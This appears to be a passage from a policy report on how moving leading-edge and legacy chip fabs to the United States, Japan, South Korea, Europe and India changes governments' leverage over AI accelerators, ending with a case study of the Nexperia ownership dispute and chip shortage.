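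Taipei's power to approve investments gives it the most leverage before a fab is built. It can refuse an investment or delay the transfer of a new process, but it cannot move a finished fab back to Taiwan. After that, its influence comes through TSMC's headquarters, whose expertise the fab still needs. That dependence would give Taipei serious leverage only in a long dispute.

The coercion formula of Clayton and colleagues gives a rough idea of what Taiwan stands to lose as its share falls. If chips are as hard to substitute as financial services, losing Taiwan's supply would raise prices about 19-fold at a 90% share and about fivefold at 70%. Taiwan is very unlikely to withhold chips from the United States, its main protector. But the price rise is also a measure of how badly the United States needs Taiwan's fabs to keep running, and the silicon shield relies on that need.

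### What the US government gains

US export controls already covered nearly all of these chips when TSMC made them in Taiwan, so a fab in Arizona adds little to the US government's power to refuse a Chinese buyer. In the earlier model, the United States is a new producing country whose decision to refuse is almost perfectly correlated with Taiwan's, because the US government largely determines both.

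Moving production to the United States gives the US government authority over the factory. Officials can inspect the premises, subpoena records and question staff without Taiwan's permission. Courts can enforce orders against the buildings and machines, while in Taiwan the US government mostly has to threaten to withhold tools or impose fines. Chips made in Arizona are also American goods, so BIS does not have to show that American technology went into making them. If a future Taiwanese government, or a Chinese customs authority enforcing a quarantine, tried to redirect TSMC's production, the Arizona fabs would be out of its reach.

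The government could also tell the fab which customers to serve first. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can require companies in the United States to accept certain contracts needed for national defence and put them ahead of other orders. In a shortage, this power could be more useful than export controls, which only let the government block exports, especially if the fabs in Taiwan had stopped production and every AI company wanted chips from Arizona.

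Subsidies provide another kind of authority, because the government can attach conditions to them. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for chip factories, of which TSMC won up to $6.6 billion in grants. For ten years a recipient may not substantially expand chip manufacturing in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The Commerce Department's 2023 rules set these limits:

- For an existing fab that makes advanced chips, growth in capacity of 5% or more counts as substantial.
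- For older "legacy" chips, which for processors means 28 nanometres and above, a recipient may not expand an existing fab by 10% or more. A new fab is allowed if at least 85% of its output goes into products for the local market.
- A recipient may not carry out joint research or license technology with certain foreign entities if the technology raises national security concerns.

A company that breaks these terms may have to return the whole grant. TSMC has a fab in Nanjing and Samsung makes memory chips in Xi'an, so both gave up some freedom in China in exchange for American money. Export controls alone would not have imposed these rules in the same form, because the grant terms bind the company by contract, wherever its headquarters are, and can cover expansion that uses no newly exported American technology.

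The grant gives the government only modest leverage over TSMC, because it amounts to 2.5% of the $265 billion project and about 5% of the company's cash and securities. The federal tax credit for chip factories is a stronger incentive. It now covers 35% of qualifying investment, and the government can take it back if the company expands in China within ten years. The subsidy conditions cover where a company builds and with whom it shares technology, but they do not require recipients to record where AI chips go or to refuse particular buyers. A government that wanted subsidies to support AI governance could add such terms. It would get the most for its money by adding them before the fab is built, while the company can still choose another country.

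In August 2025 the Trump administration converted most of Intel's remaining grants into shares, taking a stake of about 10% in the company. The government has no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters, but it received warrants to buy more shares if Intel gives up majority control of its foundry business. The government now has an interest in both Intel's commercial success and its compliance, and these could conflict when Intel wants to sell to a customer that BIS distrusts.

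### Depending on one government

There is a good case for moving production to the United States if the goal is tight control of AI chips. The move reduces the danger from an earthquake or blockade without adding a government that might sell to buyers others have refused. It also puts the fabs near the officials who write the controls and the companies that design most of the chips. Moving production to the United States weakens the existing controls less than moving it to any other new host country.

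The case for moving production is weaker if the worry is that the US government will change its export policy, as it did in 2025 and 2026 on Nvidia's H20, the H200 and the AI Diffusion Rule. Chips made in Taiwan are subject to Taiwan's export control list as well as the American one, while chips made and packaged in Arizona are subject only to the American list. Moving the fabs therefore removes a possible check on exports, although Taiwan has not yet stopped a sale that the United States wanted to allow and depends on the United States too heavily to do so lightly.

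Allied countries have a more immediate concern about access to chips during a shortage. European and Japanese AI companies already need American permission, or at least American tolerance, to buy the best accelerators, and they did even when TSMC made all of them in Taiwan. Moving production to the United States would also make their supply depend on American priorities in an emergency. In early 2021, when the US government used the Defense Production Act to secure vaccine supplies for American factories, India's largest vaccine maker complained that it could not get materials from the United States. If Taiwan's fabs stopped and most of the remaining leading-edge capacity were in Arizona, other governments could expect to wait behind American companies and the American military, and the Arizona fabs would protect them only to the extent that the US government chose to share the output.

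Lutnick's tariff policy makes this worry more reasonable, because it uses access to the American market and the location of fabs as leverage. But American fabs would still need Dutch lithography machines, Japanese materials and, for most accelerators, Korean memory. Those countries could retaliate by cutting off supplies, which would quickly hurt AI companies in the United States. The dependence is mutual as long as no country has every step of production, though the US government is trying to move several more steps to the United States.

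Concentrating chip production in the United States makes AI easier for Washington to govern but harder for anyone else to govern. While the fabs are in Taiwan, a group of other governments could in principle slow an American AI programme by withholding chips, though this is unlikely. Once there are enough fabs and packaging plants in Arizona and Texas, those governments could only withhold chipmaking machines and memory, which would take longer to have an effect because installed machines would keep working.

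## Leading-edge fabs in Japan and South Korea

The Arizona fabs make AI chips under a government that already controlled most of them. Fabs in Japan and South Korea add two more governments and, in some cases, a foundry that chooses its own customers. TSMC is building a fab in Kumamoto, in southern Japan. Rapidus, a new Japanese company, is trying to make 2-nanometre chips on the northern island of Hokkaido, and Samsung already makes them in South Korea.

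### TSMC in Kumamoto

TSMC owns about 86.5% of its Japanese subsidiary, JASM, and Sony, Denso and Toyota own the rest. JASM's first fab opened in 2024 and makes older chips, mainly for cars, industrial machines and image sensors. TSMC had planned to make 6- to 12-nanometre chips in the second fab, but in February 2026 its chief executive, Wei, told Japan's prime minister that the fab would make 3-nanometre chips instead. TSMC told Culpium that it changed the plan because of demand for AI (*TSMC's Latest Japan Announcement Shows its Increasing Savvy*, 2026).

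Taiwan's economy ministry approved the change in April. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) followed on 16 October, according to Newtalk's *台積電在熊本建3奈米廠 日本批准補助資格* (2026). The article says production will start in December 2028, about a year after METI had expected first shipments under the old plan, in late 2027. TSMC said on its October earnings call only that volume production will begin in 2028, according to SETN's *台積Q3法說／擴大2奈米產能 魏哲家談美、日設廠進度* (2026). By then TSMC should be making 1.4-nanometre chips in Taiwan, so Kumamoto would satisfy even a strict reading of Taiwan's N−2 rule.

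The fab will also be much smaller than planned. METI approved a first phase of 6,000 wafers a month, down from 48,000. Focus Taiwan reports that Taiwan's ministry approved 15,000. The final size depends on how much more money Japan provides, according to Newtalk. Japan had offered up to ¥732 billion (about $4.7 billion) for the old plan.

Even at 6,000 wafers a month, TSMC's Kumamoto fab could make processors for about 1.6 million AI accelerators a year, well over twice Huawei's reported 2026 target for its 910C. This estimate assumes that a 12-inch wafer holds about 64 dies of 800 square millimetres, close to the largest that lithography machines can print. If 70% of the dies work and each accelerator uses two, a wafer yields about 22 accelerators. TSMC is unlikely to use every Kumamoto wafer for AI, but a fab that is minor by TSMC's standards can still matter a great deal to a government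 that wants to restrict AI chips.

METI also approved a plan for the first fab to stop making 12- to 16-nanometre chips and concentrate on 22- to 28-nanometre ones. The fab will then fall outside the US foundry due diligence rule, which covers logic chips at 16 nanometres and below. The changes make the supply of AI chips more resilient, but Japanese carmakers lose some of the local supply that the subsidies were originally meant to secure.

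Kumamoto also has earthquakes. One interrupted JASM's production in the summer of 2026, and the fab was back to normal by early August (Chiang, 2026, *Kumamoto semiconductor production recovers, TSMC's Japan subsidiary returns to normal operations*). After the stronger earthquakes of April 2016, Sony's nearby image-sensor plant took more than three months to return to full production. Making chips in both Kumamoto and Tainan still helps protect supply because the same earthquake won't hit both places.

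Kumamoto's AI processors will also need packaging. TSMC has had a packaging research centre in Japan since 2022, and *TSMC expands Japan footprint with 3nm fab, advanced packaging push* (Wang, 2026) reports that the company is expanding its advanced packaging work there. Unless that work leads to a large plant, the processors will have to go to Taiwan, or to the new packaging plants in Arizona if those open on schedule.

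### Rapidus in Hokkaido

Eight Japanese companies founded Rapidus in 2022, when Japan had no company that could make advanced logic chips. Rapidus's technology comes from IBM, which announced a 2-nanometre process in 2021 but has no fabs to mass-produce chips with it. More than 150 Rapidus engineers went to Albany, New York, to learn the process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (2026). Rapidus is now adapting it to a single fab in Chitose.

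The Japanese government is providing most of Rapidus' funding. METI's June 2026 funding plan totals about ¥2.9 trillion ($18 billion) through fiscal 2027, including ¥250 billion for shares in the company. The government had approved up to ¥2.454 trillion by April, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Rapidus 631.5 B. Yen in Additional Aid* (2026). Private companies put in ¥167.6 billion in the February funding round. Together, the METI plan and this private investment leave Rapidus roughly ¥2 trillion short of the ¥5 trillion it may need to reach stable 2-nanometre production. TSMC raised its 2026 capital budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion. At that rate, it spends as much as Japan's whole planned contribution in less than four months.

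In return, the government has a "golden share" in Rapidus that lets it veto major decisions, including share transfers and technology partnerships. The government has only about 11.5% of the votes, but would have roughly 60% if the company's performance deteriorated. Tokyo therefore has far more direct influence over Rapidus than over TSMC's fabs in Kumamoto. The government would also lose the most money if Rapidus failed to find customers.

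Rapidus made quick progress at first. It received an EUV machine from ASML in December 2024 and produced its first 2-nanometre transistors in July 2025. The company's president, Atsuyoshi Koike, did not disclose how many of the trial chips worked, according to Bloomberg Law's *Japan Inches Toward AI Goals With Rapidus’ First Chip Prototype* (2025).

Rapidus has working transistors, but reports in November 2026 said it was having much more trouble combining them into working SRAM cells (Shilov, *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*, 2026). SRAM is the small, fast memory built into a processor, and an advanced chip needs hundreds of millions of these cells. People familiar with the project, cited by Eastmoney, said Rapidus needed stable SRAM production by the summer of 2026 to meet its schedule and was at least months behind (*日本芯片初创Rapidus或无法如期量产 关键SRAM技术未能取得突破*,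 2026).

Rapidus appears to be far behind TSMC in developing new processes. About a year before its planned start of production, Rapidus reportedly had no usable SRAM. In July 2026, TSMC was getting close to 90% yield on a 256-megabit SRAM test chip for its 1.4-nanometre process, which it does not plan to put into volume production until 2028.

EconoTimes' *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production* (2026) reports that Rapidus said it still aimed to begin mass production in the second half of fiscal 2027 (October 2027 to March 2028) and that its research details were confidential. Three weeks later, the company changed its plan. It will start with standard chips for uses such as cars and robots, and will not mass-produce its high-performance chips for AI data centres until fiscal 2028 or later, according to a Nikkei Asia report relayed by Faisal (2026) in *Rapidus Delays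 Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028*. A company executive attributed the delay to growing demands from customers, not to SRAM.

Most of those customers are still prospective. By February Rapidus was talking to more than 60 companies and had given about ten of them preliminary prices, but in July none had committed to a large order. Rapidus is developing an AI accelerator with the Canadian company Tenstorrent for devices outside data centres. Fujitsu is developing an AI chip for servers, and Rapidus planned to make its first 2-nanometre test chips for customers by late 2026, according to TrendForce.

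Rapidus also wants to package its own chips. About ¥117 billion of the research funding that METI approved for fiscal 2026 is for packaging and other late production steps. *Rapidus links 2nm chips, HBM and advanced packaging in AI foundry strategy* (Li, 2026) describes packaging as a central part of the company's strategy. If this works, Rapidus could produce accelerators without Taiwan, though it would still have to buy high-bandwidth memory. Before 2028, Rapidus will do almost nothing to increase the world's supply of AI chips or reduce governments' control of them.

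### Samsung in South Korea

Samsung started 2-nanometre production in 2025, the same year as TSMC, Tom's Hardware reports. Its early output included a processor for Samsung's own phones. But its foundry business had only roughly a tenth of TSMC's revenue in 2025. Samsung does not publish its yields.

Samsung is unusual because it can make all the main parts of an accelerator. It makes processors and high-bandwidth memory, and its I-Cube packaging technology places both on an interposer, much as CoWoS does. The South Korean start-up Rebellions has used all three for its Rebel-Quad accelerator, which has four 4-nanometre processor dies. Such an accelerator can be made without TSMC, although Rebellions sells far fewer than Nvidia.

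Several other AI companies use Samsung's foundry. The Japanese company Preferred Networks ordered a 2-nanometre accelerator with I-Cube packaging in 2024, and Tesla's much larger 2-nanometre order is for Samsung's fab in Texas. In March 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Samsung was manufacturing the Groq 3, a chip for running AI models. Because the chip keeps data in SRAM on the processor, it can do some AI work without high-bandwidth memory or CoWoS packaging, the two main limits on accelerator output in 2025.

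These orders show that Samsung can make AI chips commercially, but they don't show that it could replace TSMC, which still makes the processors for Nvidia's main accelerators. The strongest evidence of Samsung's ability is at 4 nanometres. Large 2-nanometre accelerators are harder to make because a bigger die is more likely to contain a defect, so success with phone processors is weak evidence that Samsung can make them.

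| | TSMC, Kumamoto | Rapidus, Hokkaido | Samsung, South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it make AI accelerators in volume? | No; 3-nanometre processors due from December 2028 | No; AI data-centre chips due in fiscal 2028 or later | Yes at 4 nanometres; unproven for large 2-nanometre accelerators |
| Who screens customers? | TSMC | Rapidus | Samsung |
| Who licenses exports? | Japan and the US; also Taiwan for chips packaged there | Japan and the US | South Korea and the US |
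| Does it need US tools? | Yes | Yes, and IBM's process | Yes |
| Does it need ASML machines? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it need packaging in Taiwan? | Probably, unless plants in Arizona or Japan are ready | Not if its own packaging works | No |

### Japanese and Korean export licences

METI licenses Japan's exports under a 1949 law on foreign exchange and trade, and South Korea's trade and industry ministry licenses that country's exports under the Foreign Trade Act. Both ministries rely largely on the Wassenaar Arrangement's list of sensitive goods, which is agreed by consensus among 42 countries, including Russia. The list has no equivalent to the American performance limits for AI chips. Japan and South Korea can add their own items, and both can block exports of unlisted goods that might go into weapons.

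The American licence requirement is therefore usually the stricter one for AI accelerators, and the foreign direct product rule applies it to all three foundries. The US government has a second legal claim to jurisdiction over Rapidus because IBM developed the company's process in New York. Since December 2024, American rules have also covered Korean high-bandwidth memory bound for China.

The host governments have more say over manufacturing technology. In 2024 METI began to require licences to export know-how for making gate-all-around transistors, the type used in 2-nanometre chips. South Korea restricts the export of "national core technologies", including advanced chip processes, so Samsung may need its government's approval before it transfers a process to a fab abroad. Taiwan has similar power over TSMC.

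Japan has also used export licences against South Korea. In July 2019 it ended simplified licensing for three chemicals that Korean companies needed to make chips and displays, and required an individual licence for each shipment. Japan said it was concerned about how South Korea managed sensitive goods, but the South Korean government saw the move as retaliation for court rulings on wartime forced labour. Shipments continued with delays, and Korean companies looked for other suppliers. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023. The dispute was between two American allies and did not arise from a disagreement about China.

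### Why it matters who owns the fab

A TSMC fab in Japan brings in another government, but TSMC still checks the customers. Suppose a front company like Sophgo has a 10% chance of deceiving any one foundry's checks. Its chance of deceiving TSMC would be about 10% whether TSMC had one fab or three fabs in three countries. If TSMC, Samsung and Rapidus all made suitable chips and checked their customers independently, the chance that at least one accepted the front company would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

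The three foundries' checks would not be fully independent, because all three would have to follow the same American due diligence rule, and a convincing lie might fool them all. Competing foundries may also be slow to share suspicions about a customer. BIS could partly make up for this by comparing the foundries' quarterly reports to see when a designer dropped by one foundry turns up at another. This would work only for designers in a category that the foundries report.

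Independent foundries also compete for the same customers. According to SETN, TSMC's Wei said in October 2026 that the company had no intention of leaving business to competitors. Kim (2026), in *Will the Global Foundry Landscape Be Shifted with Japan’s Revival?*, describes Japan's investments as a possible shift in that competition. Refusing a questionable buyer would cost Rapidus more than it would cost TSMC, because Rapidus plans to grow from about 6,000 to 25,000 wafers a month within a year of starting production and will need to fill that capacity quickly to lower its costs.

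Samsung has made AI chips for China before. In December 2019, Samsung and the Chinese internet company Baidu announced that Samsung would make Baidu's Kunlun accelerator on its 14-nanometre process, with high-bandwidth memory and I-Cube packaging. The arrangement was legal, and the chip was modest by today's standards, but it shows that a Chinese designer could get a complete accelerator without TSMC. Under weaker controls, Samsung would have a commercial reason to offer the same service again.

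For now, Samsung has good reasons to refuse. Its memory business earns far more than its foundry and depends on American tools and customers. Like TSMC, Samsung suspended some Chinese shipments in November 2026. Rapidus has no profitable business to protect, but it could hardly defy the US government while using IBM's process, and the Japanese government would be unlikely to let it try.

Unlike additional TSMC fabs, independently owned fabs provide resilience against problems that spread across TSMC. In August 2018, a computer virus spread through TSMC's network and stopped machines at several of its fabs in Taiwan for up to three days. A similar fault, or a flaw in a process that TSMC uses everywhere, could also affect its fabs in Kumamoto and Arizona. Samsung would probably be unaffected, but it could help only customers who already had designs for its process.

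### Korean fabs in China

Samsung and SK Hynix also make memory chips in China, in plants that depend on American equipment. Samsung makes roughly 40% of its NAND flash, the memory used for storage, in Xi'an. SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND flash in Dalian. None of these plants makes AI processors, but they offer the best evidence of how an ally behaves when US export controls threaten its largest companies.

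In October 2022 BIS began to require licences for American chipmaking tools going to advanced fabs in China, including foreign-owned ones. It gave Samsung and SK Hynix one-year exemptions. In October 2023 it replaced these with "validated end-user" status, which had no expiry date and let their Chinese plants receive approved American equipment without individual licences. South Korea's government had lobbied for this and presented it as a diplomatic success.

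On 29 August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw the status at the end of the year. It said it would license what the plants needed to keep operating, but not equipment to expand them or upgrade their technology. BIS expected about 1,000 additional licence applications a year. In late December the US government instead approved a year's worth of equipment for each company, Reuters reported. These approvals covered 2026, so the companies need a new decision for 2027. TSMC's fab in Nanjing, which makes older logic chips, went through the same change.

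BIS called the old status a loophole and argued that it put American companies at a disadvantage, since no American-owned fab in China had it. There are also security reasons for limiting the plants. The Chinese government could seize equipment in Xi'an or Wuxi in a crisis, and workers can take what they learn to Chinese competitors. South Korea shares some of this concern, and its prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with passing memory technology to CXMT, China's main DRAM maker.

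But the South Korean government had strong reasons to object. Its companies had invested tens of billions of dollars, mostly before the controls existed, in plants they could not move. The trade ministry told Washington that the plants' stable operation mattered to the world's chip supply. A memory plant that cannot upgrade also becomes uncompetitive within a few years, and much of its business could go to Chinese companies such as CXMT, which the controls are supposed to hold back.

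The memory shortage in 2026 strengthened Korea's argument. METI's June 2026 document cites a forecast by World Semiconductor Trade Statistics, an industry body, that memory sales would grow by about 250% in 2026, largely because of AI servers. If the plants in China had stopped, Samsung and SK Hynix would have had to choose between making ordinary memory in South Korea and making more high-bandwidth memory for AI. American AI companies would have suffered too, which may be why the US government formally tightened the permissions but let equipment shipments continue.

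SK Hynix gave up on installing EUV machines at its plant in Wuxi. In January 2024, Korean newspapers reported that the company planned instead to send partly finished wafers to South Korea for the EUV step and then return them to China. This would comply with the ban on moving the machines to China but reduce the ban's effect on the plant.

Another disagreement arose in 2023, when China banned operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips from Micron, the American memory maker. The Financial Times had reported in April that the US government wanted South Korea to urge its companies not to take over Micron's sales in China. After the ban, a South Korean official said the companies should decide. The request involved no American tool or licence, so the US government had to rely on persuasion, and it got much less than it wanted.

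Annual approvals give Washington a chance to bargain every year. They also give Samsung and SK Hynix a reason to try Chinese equipment in their Chinese plants, because the companies cannot be sure of getting American parts the following year. Orders from two of the world's best memory makers would give Chinese toolmakers money and demanding customers to learn from, and could in time weaken the dependence on American tools that US controls rely on.

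## Subsidized fabs in Europe and India, and the Nexperia dispute

Japan and South Korea have fabs that make AI processors or should within a few years. Europe and India are also spending heavily on fabs, but mostly for older chips used in cars, appliances and factory machines, so these fabs will add little to the supply of AI accelerators and barely affect who can buy them. A dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes even simpler chips, is more informative because governments at both ends of its supply chain used their power over the company at the same time.

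### Dresden and Dholera

TSMC owns 70% of the European Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (ESMC), which is building a fab in Dresden, Germany. Bosch, Infineon and NXP own 10% each. The builders finished the main structure in September 2026, and ESMC's president said the project was on schedule and within budget, according to Focus Taiwan's *Construction of TSMC fab in Germany on track* (2026).

*Richtfest für neue Dresdner ESMC-Mikrochip-Fabrik* (2026) reports that the production machines will arrive in the second half of 2027. *台積電ESMC估2027年底生產* (廖, 2026) reports that production should begin at the end of that year. That leaves six months at most to install and test the machines, so ESMC may make only its first wafers in 2027. The European Commission expected the fab to reach full capacity in 2029.

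India's first large commercial fab is in Dholera, in the western state of Gujarat. Tata Electronics will own and run it, using technology licensed from the Taiwanese foundry Powerchip (PSMC). On 3 December 2026, Webindia123's *Global Partners line up for Tata Electronics' Dholera Fab* described construction as being at an advanced stage.

| | ESMC, Dresden | Tata, Dholera |
|---|---|---|
| Processes | 22–28 and 12–16 nanometres | 28–110 nanometres, starting with 90 and 55 |
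| Planned capacity | 40,000 wafers a month | 50,000 wafers a month |
| Cost | more than €10 billion | about $11 billion |
| Subsidy | about €5 billion | about 70% of the cost |
| Main products | chips for cars and industry | microcontrollers, power-management chips, display drivers |
| Expected start | end of 2027 | mid-2028 |

India's central government is paying half the cost of the Dholera fab, and Gujarat's contribution brings the total subsidy to about 70%. Clarke's *Tata’s Indian fab to produce silicon in 2026, say reports* gives a figure of 70% for this fab and a Tata packaging plant in Assam. India is therefore paying about as much as Germany for each wafer of monthly capacity, but for considerably older technology.

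The Dholera plan has also become less ambitious. Tata first expected to start production by the end of 2026. In July 2026 Bloomberg reported that the fab would begin mainly with 90-nanometre chips, according to TrendForce's *Tata’s India Fab Reportedly to Launch at 90nm Instead of 28nm* (2026). TSMC was selling such chips in the mid-2000s. Tata's spokesperson replied that the plan had always been to start with 55 and 90 nanometres and add 28 later. But 张 quotes Tata's chairman writing in an annual report that the group had chosen to begin with 28 nanometres. Powerchip's chairman said the same, according to Inc42's *Tata’s Dholera Plant Likely To Roll Out India’s First Chip*. New chipmakers normally start with an easier process, but Tata seems to have changed its plan.

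### Europe's missing leading-edge fab

Intel's two planned fabs in Magdeburg, in central Germany, were the closest Europe came to getting a new leading-edge fab. In June 2023 the German government promised Intel €9.9 billion towards the fabs, which would have cost about €30 billion and used Intel's newest processes. Intel was losing money and had few outside customers for its foundry. It postponed the project in September 2024 and cancelled it in July 2025, along with a packaging plant in Poland.

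After this cancellation, the European Chips Act had its first major success with a €5 billion Infineon fab in Dresden, according to *Infineon opens €5 billion Dresden fab, EU Chips Act's first win* (Stan, 2026). The fab makes power chips, which supply electronics with electricity at the right voltage. Power chips cannot run AI models, but AI data centres need many of them, so the fab helps AI developers a little.

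The European Chips Act, which took effect in 2023, aims to raise Europe's share of the world chip market to 20% by 2030. In April 2025 the European Court of Auditors said Europe was very unlikely to reach that target, citing a forecast of 11.7%. The act allows governments to subsidize a fab if it is the first of its kind in Europe, even if similar fabs exist elsewhere, which allowed Germany to support a fab in Dresden. The act's funding for leading-edge chips has mainly gone to research, including a pilot line at the Belgian institute imec for processes beyond 2 nanometres.

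All 27 member states called for a revised Chips Act in September 2025, in a declaration organized by the Netherlands. Its aims were prosperity, resilience and "indispensability", which means keeping technologies that other countries cannot do without. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) presents a second Chips Act as a way to prevent more shortages like those Nexperia's customers suffered. Indispensability could justify spending more on lithography and research, where European companies are already ahead, instead of on a copy of TSMC's newest fab. A leading-edge fab that Europe subsidized in 2027 would add little before the early 2030s.

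### How these fabs could come to matter for AI

ESMC could in principle make an older AI accelerator like Nvidia's V100, which launched in 2017 and used a 12-nanometre TSMC process. One Blackwell does about as many 16-bit calculations per second as 18 V100s, which together use more than five times as much electricity. If ESMC used a tenth of its capacity for chips the size of a V100, and 70% of them worked, it could make just over 2 million working chips a year, with the combined computing speed of about 120,000 Blackwells.

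This is unlikely, because each of those chips would need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which are scarce. A buyer who could get 2 million sets of memory and packaging would do much better to use them on modern processors. The US foundry due diligence rule would also cover such chips. Dholera's chips fall outside the rule, but they are far less suitable for AI.

TSMC has not announced any plan to run modern processes in Dresden. It told investors in July 2026 that ESMC was for automotive and industrial chips and that its three additional 3-nanometre fabs would be in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan. To run modern processes there, TSMC would need to put EUV machines in a new or rebuilt Dresden fab, find customers for it, and get Taiwan's approval to move the technology.

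Intel has a quicker option in Leixlip, Ireland, where it has used EUV machines since 2023, mostly to make its own processors. If it began making accelerators there for other companies, Ireland and the European Union would gain authority over a finished AI processor. Europe's influence over AI chips now comes almost entirely from equipment, especially Dutch licences for ASML's machines.

India may gain influence through packaging sooner than through fabs. In July 2026 the Indian government approved a second subsidy programme, worth 1,275 billion rupees ($13.3 billion), for new projects. It covers advanced packaging and research on newer processes, according to The Pioneer's *Semicon 2.0* (2026). Prokerala's *Centre approves 'Semicon 2.0' with Rs 1,27,500 crore outlay* (2026) reports that nine of the 12 plants approved under the first programme package chips and only one is a conventional silicon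 fab. Micron already packages memory in Gujarat, though not the stacked memory used in accelerators.

If a foundry or memory maker moved a large part of its accelerator packaging to India, the Indian government could hold up finished accelerators even without an advanced fab. India has joined Pax Silica, a US-led group on chip supply chains, so it might well follow American controls. But it has its own relations with Russia and other countries that the United States restricts.

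### From an ownership dispute to a chip shortage

Nexperia, a former part of Philips based in Nijmegen, makes transistors, diodes and simple logic chips that often cost a few cents each. The Chinese electronics company Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan. Nexperia made its wafers in Hamburg and Manchester and packaged most of its chips in Dongguan, in southern China. It also had packaging plants in Malaysia and the Philippines. About 70% of its shipments came from Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

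In December 2024 the US government put Wingtech, which Zhang Xuezheng controlled, on the Entity List. The restrictions did not yet cover its subsidiary Nexperia, which was a separate legal company. Dutch News' *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025) reports that in June 2025 US officials warned the Dutch government that Nexperia could lose access to the American market if Zhang stayed on as its chief executive. On 29 September BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed company, including Nexperia.

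The next day the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act for the first time since 1952. His order let him block or reverse decisions at Nexperia that threatened the company's future in Europe or its supply of chips. The government said Zhang had improperly transferred assets, money and technology to a foreign company. Zhang denied wrongdoing and blamed Nexperia's European managers. He said he had expanded production in China to protect the company from geopolitical shocks, according to Crypto News Navigator's *Court upholds suspension and orders six month probe into Nexperia*.

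On 1 October, in its first emergency rulings, an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang and put nearly all of Wingtech's shares under independent management. Nexperia's own officials had brought the case. Wingtech complained that the judges made these rulings in a single day without hearing its side, according to Just Auto's *Wingtech takes Nexperia control battle*. The Dutch government maintained that the court acted independently of the minister.

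On 4 October China's commerce ministry barred Nexperia's Chinese plants from exporting. The Independent's *Court orders investigation into China-owned chipmaker Nexperia* describes how carmakers around the world scrambled for other supplies. Infineon, Onsemi and other companies make similar parts, but a carmaker has to test and approve each replacement, which can take months. Honda halted production at a plant in Mexico and cut output in the United States and Canada. It later estimated that the shortage would reduce its annual profit by about ¥150 billion ($1 billion), which is roughly half of Nexperia's yearly sales. Honda's loss illustrates Akimitsu's point that losing a very cheap input can be very expensive.

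In late October Nexperia's headquarters stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, saying the Chinese unit had not paid for them, so the plant would run out of material even if China let it export again. Trump and Xi met on 30 October, and China then agreed to let shipments resume. The US government suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year. On 19 November Karremans suspended his order too, calling China's steps "a show of goodwill".

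### Two halves of a company

Within eight weeks all three governments had suspended or eased the measures that started the dispute, but Nexperia's supply chain did not recover. In February 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered an investigation of the company and kept Zhang suspended. It found that the split between the Chinese unit and the rest of Nexperia had severely disrupted production, according to Just Auto's *Dutch court orders Nexperia probe*.

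Each half has since tried to replace what it used to get from the other. The Chinese unit began looking for other wafers in the last quarter of 2025 and by July and August 2026 was running trial production with Chinese wafers. It expects to make its three main product lines entirely in China by the end of the year. The European side is adding packaging capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and hiring outside manufacturers. It is also preparing for Tata to make some of its transistors in Dholera, so the Indian fab may give carmakers some resilience, though not before 2028.

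The two sides are also suing each other. In May 2026 Wingtech asked a court in Dongguan for 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) and the restoration of its control over Nexperia. In August the court froze 2.1 billion yuan of assets, including stakes in five Chinese subsidiaries, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Nexperia (2026) said the freeze did not affect its daily operations. Li (2026) reports in *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* that in November Nexperia sought $2 billion from Wingtech and others for allegedly building a rival supply chain. Wingtech rejects the claim.

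On 11 November the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing Nexperia's business or face fines of up to €300 million. It also allowed the court-appointed officials to look for new investors. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that Wingtech says the officials had proposed leaving it the Chinese companies and selling control of the rest. The officials say they are not currently trying to split Nexperia or sell a majority stake. Wingtech plans to appeal and argues that the ruling has no legal force in China.

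Karremans wanted to keep Nexperia's chips available to Europe in an emergency, and he told the company that normal production could continue. Within days Europe was short of the chips. The Dutch intervention clearly contributed to the shortage, but it was not the only cause. If the minister and the court had done nothing, the Affiliates Rule would have cut Nexperia off from American suppliers, and Zhang might have moved more of the company's technology to China. Europe might have lost its supply more slowly, but perhaps permanently.

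Britain had intervened in Nexperia with much less trouble. In 2022 it ordered the company to sell a fab in Newport, Wales, on security grounds, and Nexperia sold it to the American company Vishay in 2024. China did not block exports in response. The British order affected one fab, while the Dutch dispute was about control of the whole company, including plants that China could close. A government that wants to intervene in a chip company should probably first find out which production steps lie in countries that might retaliate, and stockpile what those countries supply.

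About 70% of Nexperia's shipments depended on European wafers and Chinese packaging. Either side could stop these shipments, but neither could make the same chips alone. The Chinese government could therefore block exports in October, but it could not keep the Dongguan plant productive once the wafers stopped. The plant needed new suppliers and recovered gradually over most of a year.

The European Union's own emergency powers would have had the same problem. Under the Chips Act, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, can declare a crisis if the European Commission proposes it. The Commission can then require some subsidized fabs to prioritize certain orders, a condition ESMC accepted in return for its subsidy. This power would help with chips made and packaged in Europe, but Nexperia's European wafers still had to go to Asia for packaging.

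### What carries over to AI chips

AI accelerators are also made in successive steps in different countries. American, Taiwanese, South Korean, Japanese and Dutch companies each supply something that buyers cannot quickly replace, so each of those governments could interrupt production. If each had a 2% chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one interruption would be 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. The real risk is probably much lower, because the other four governments depend on the United States for security and none of them gains from a shortage. But Japan's 2019 restrictions on chemical exports to South Korea show that US partners sometimes restrict supplies to each other.

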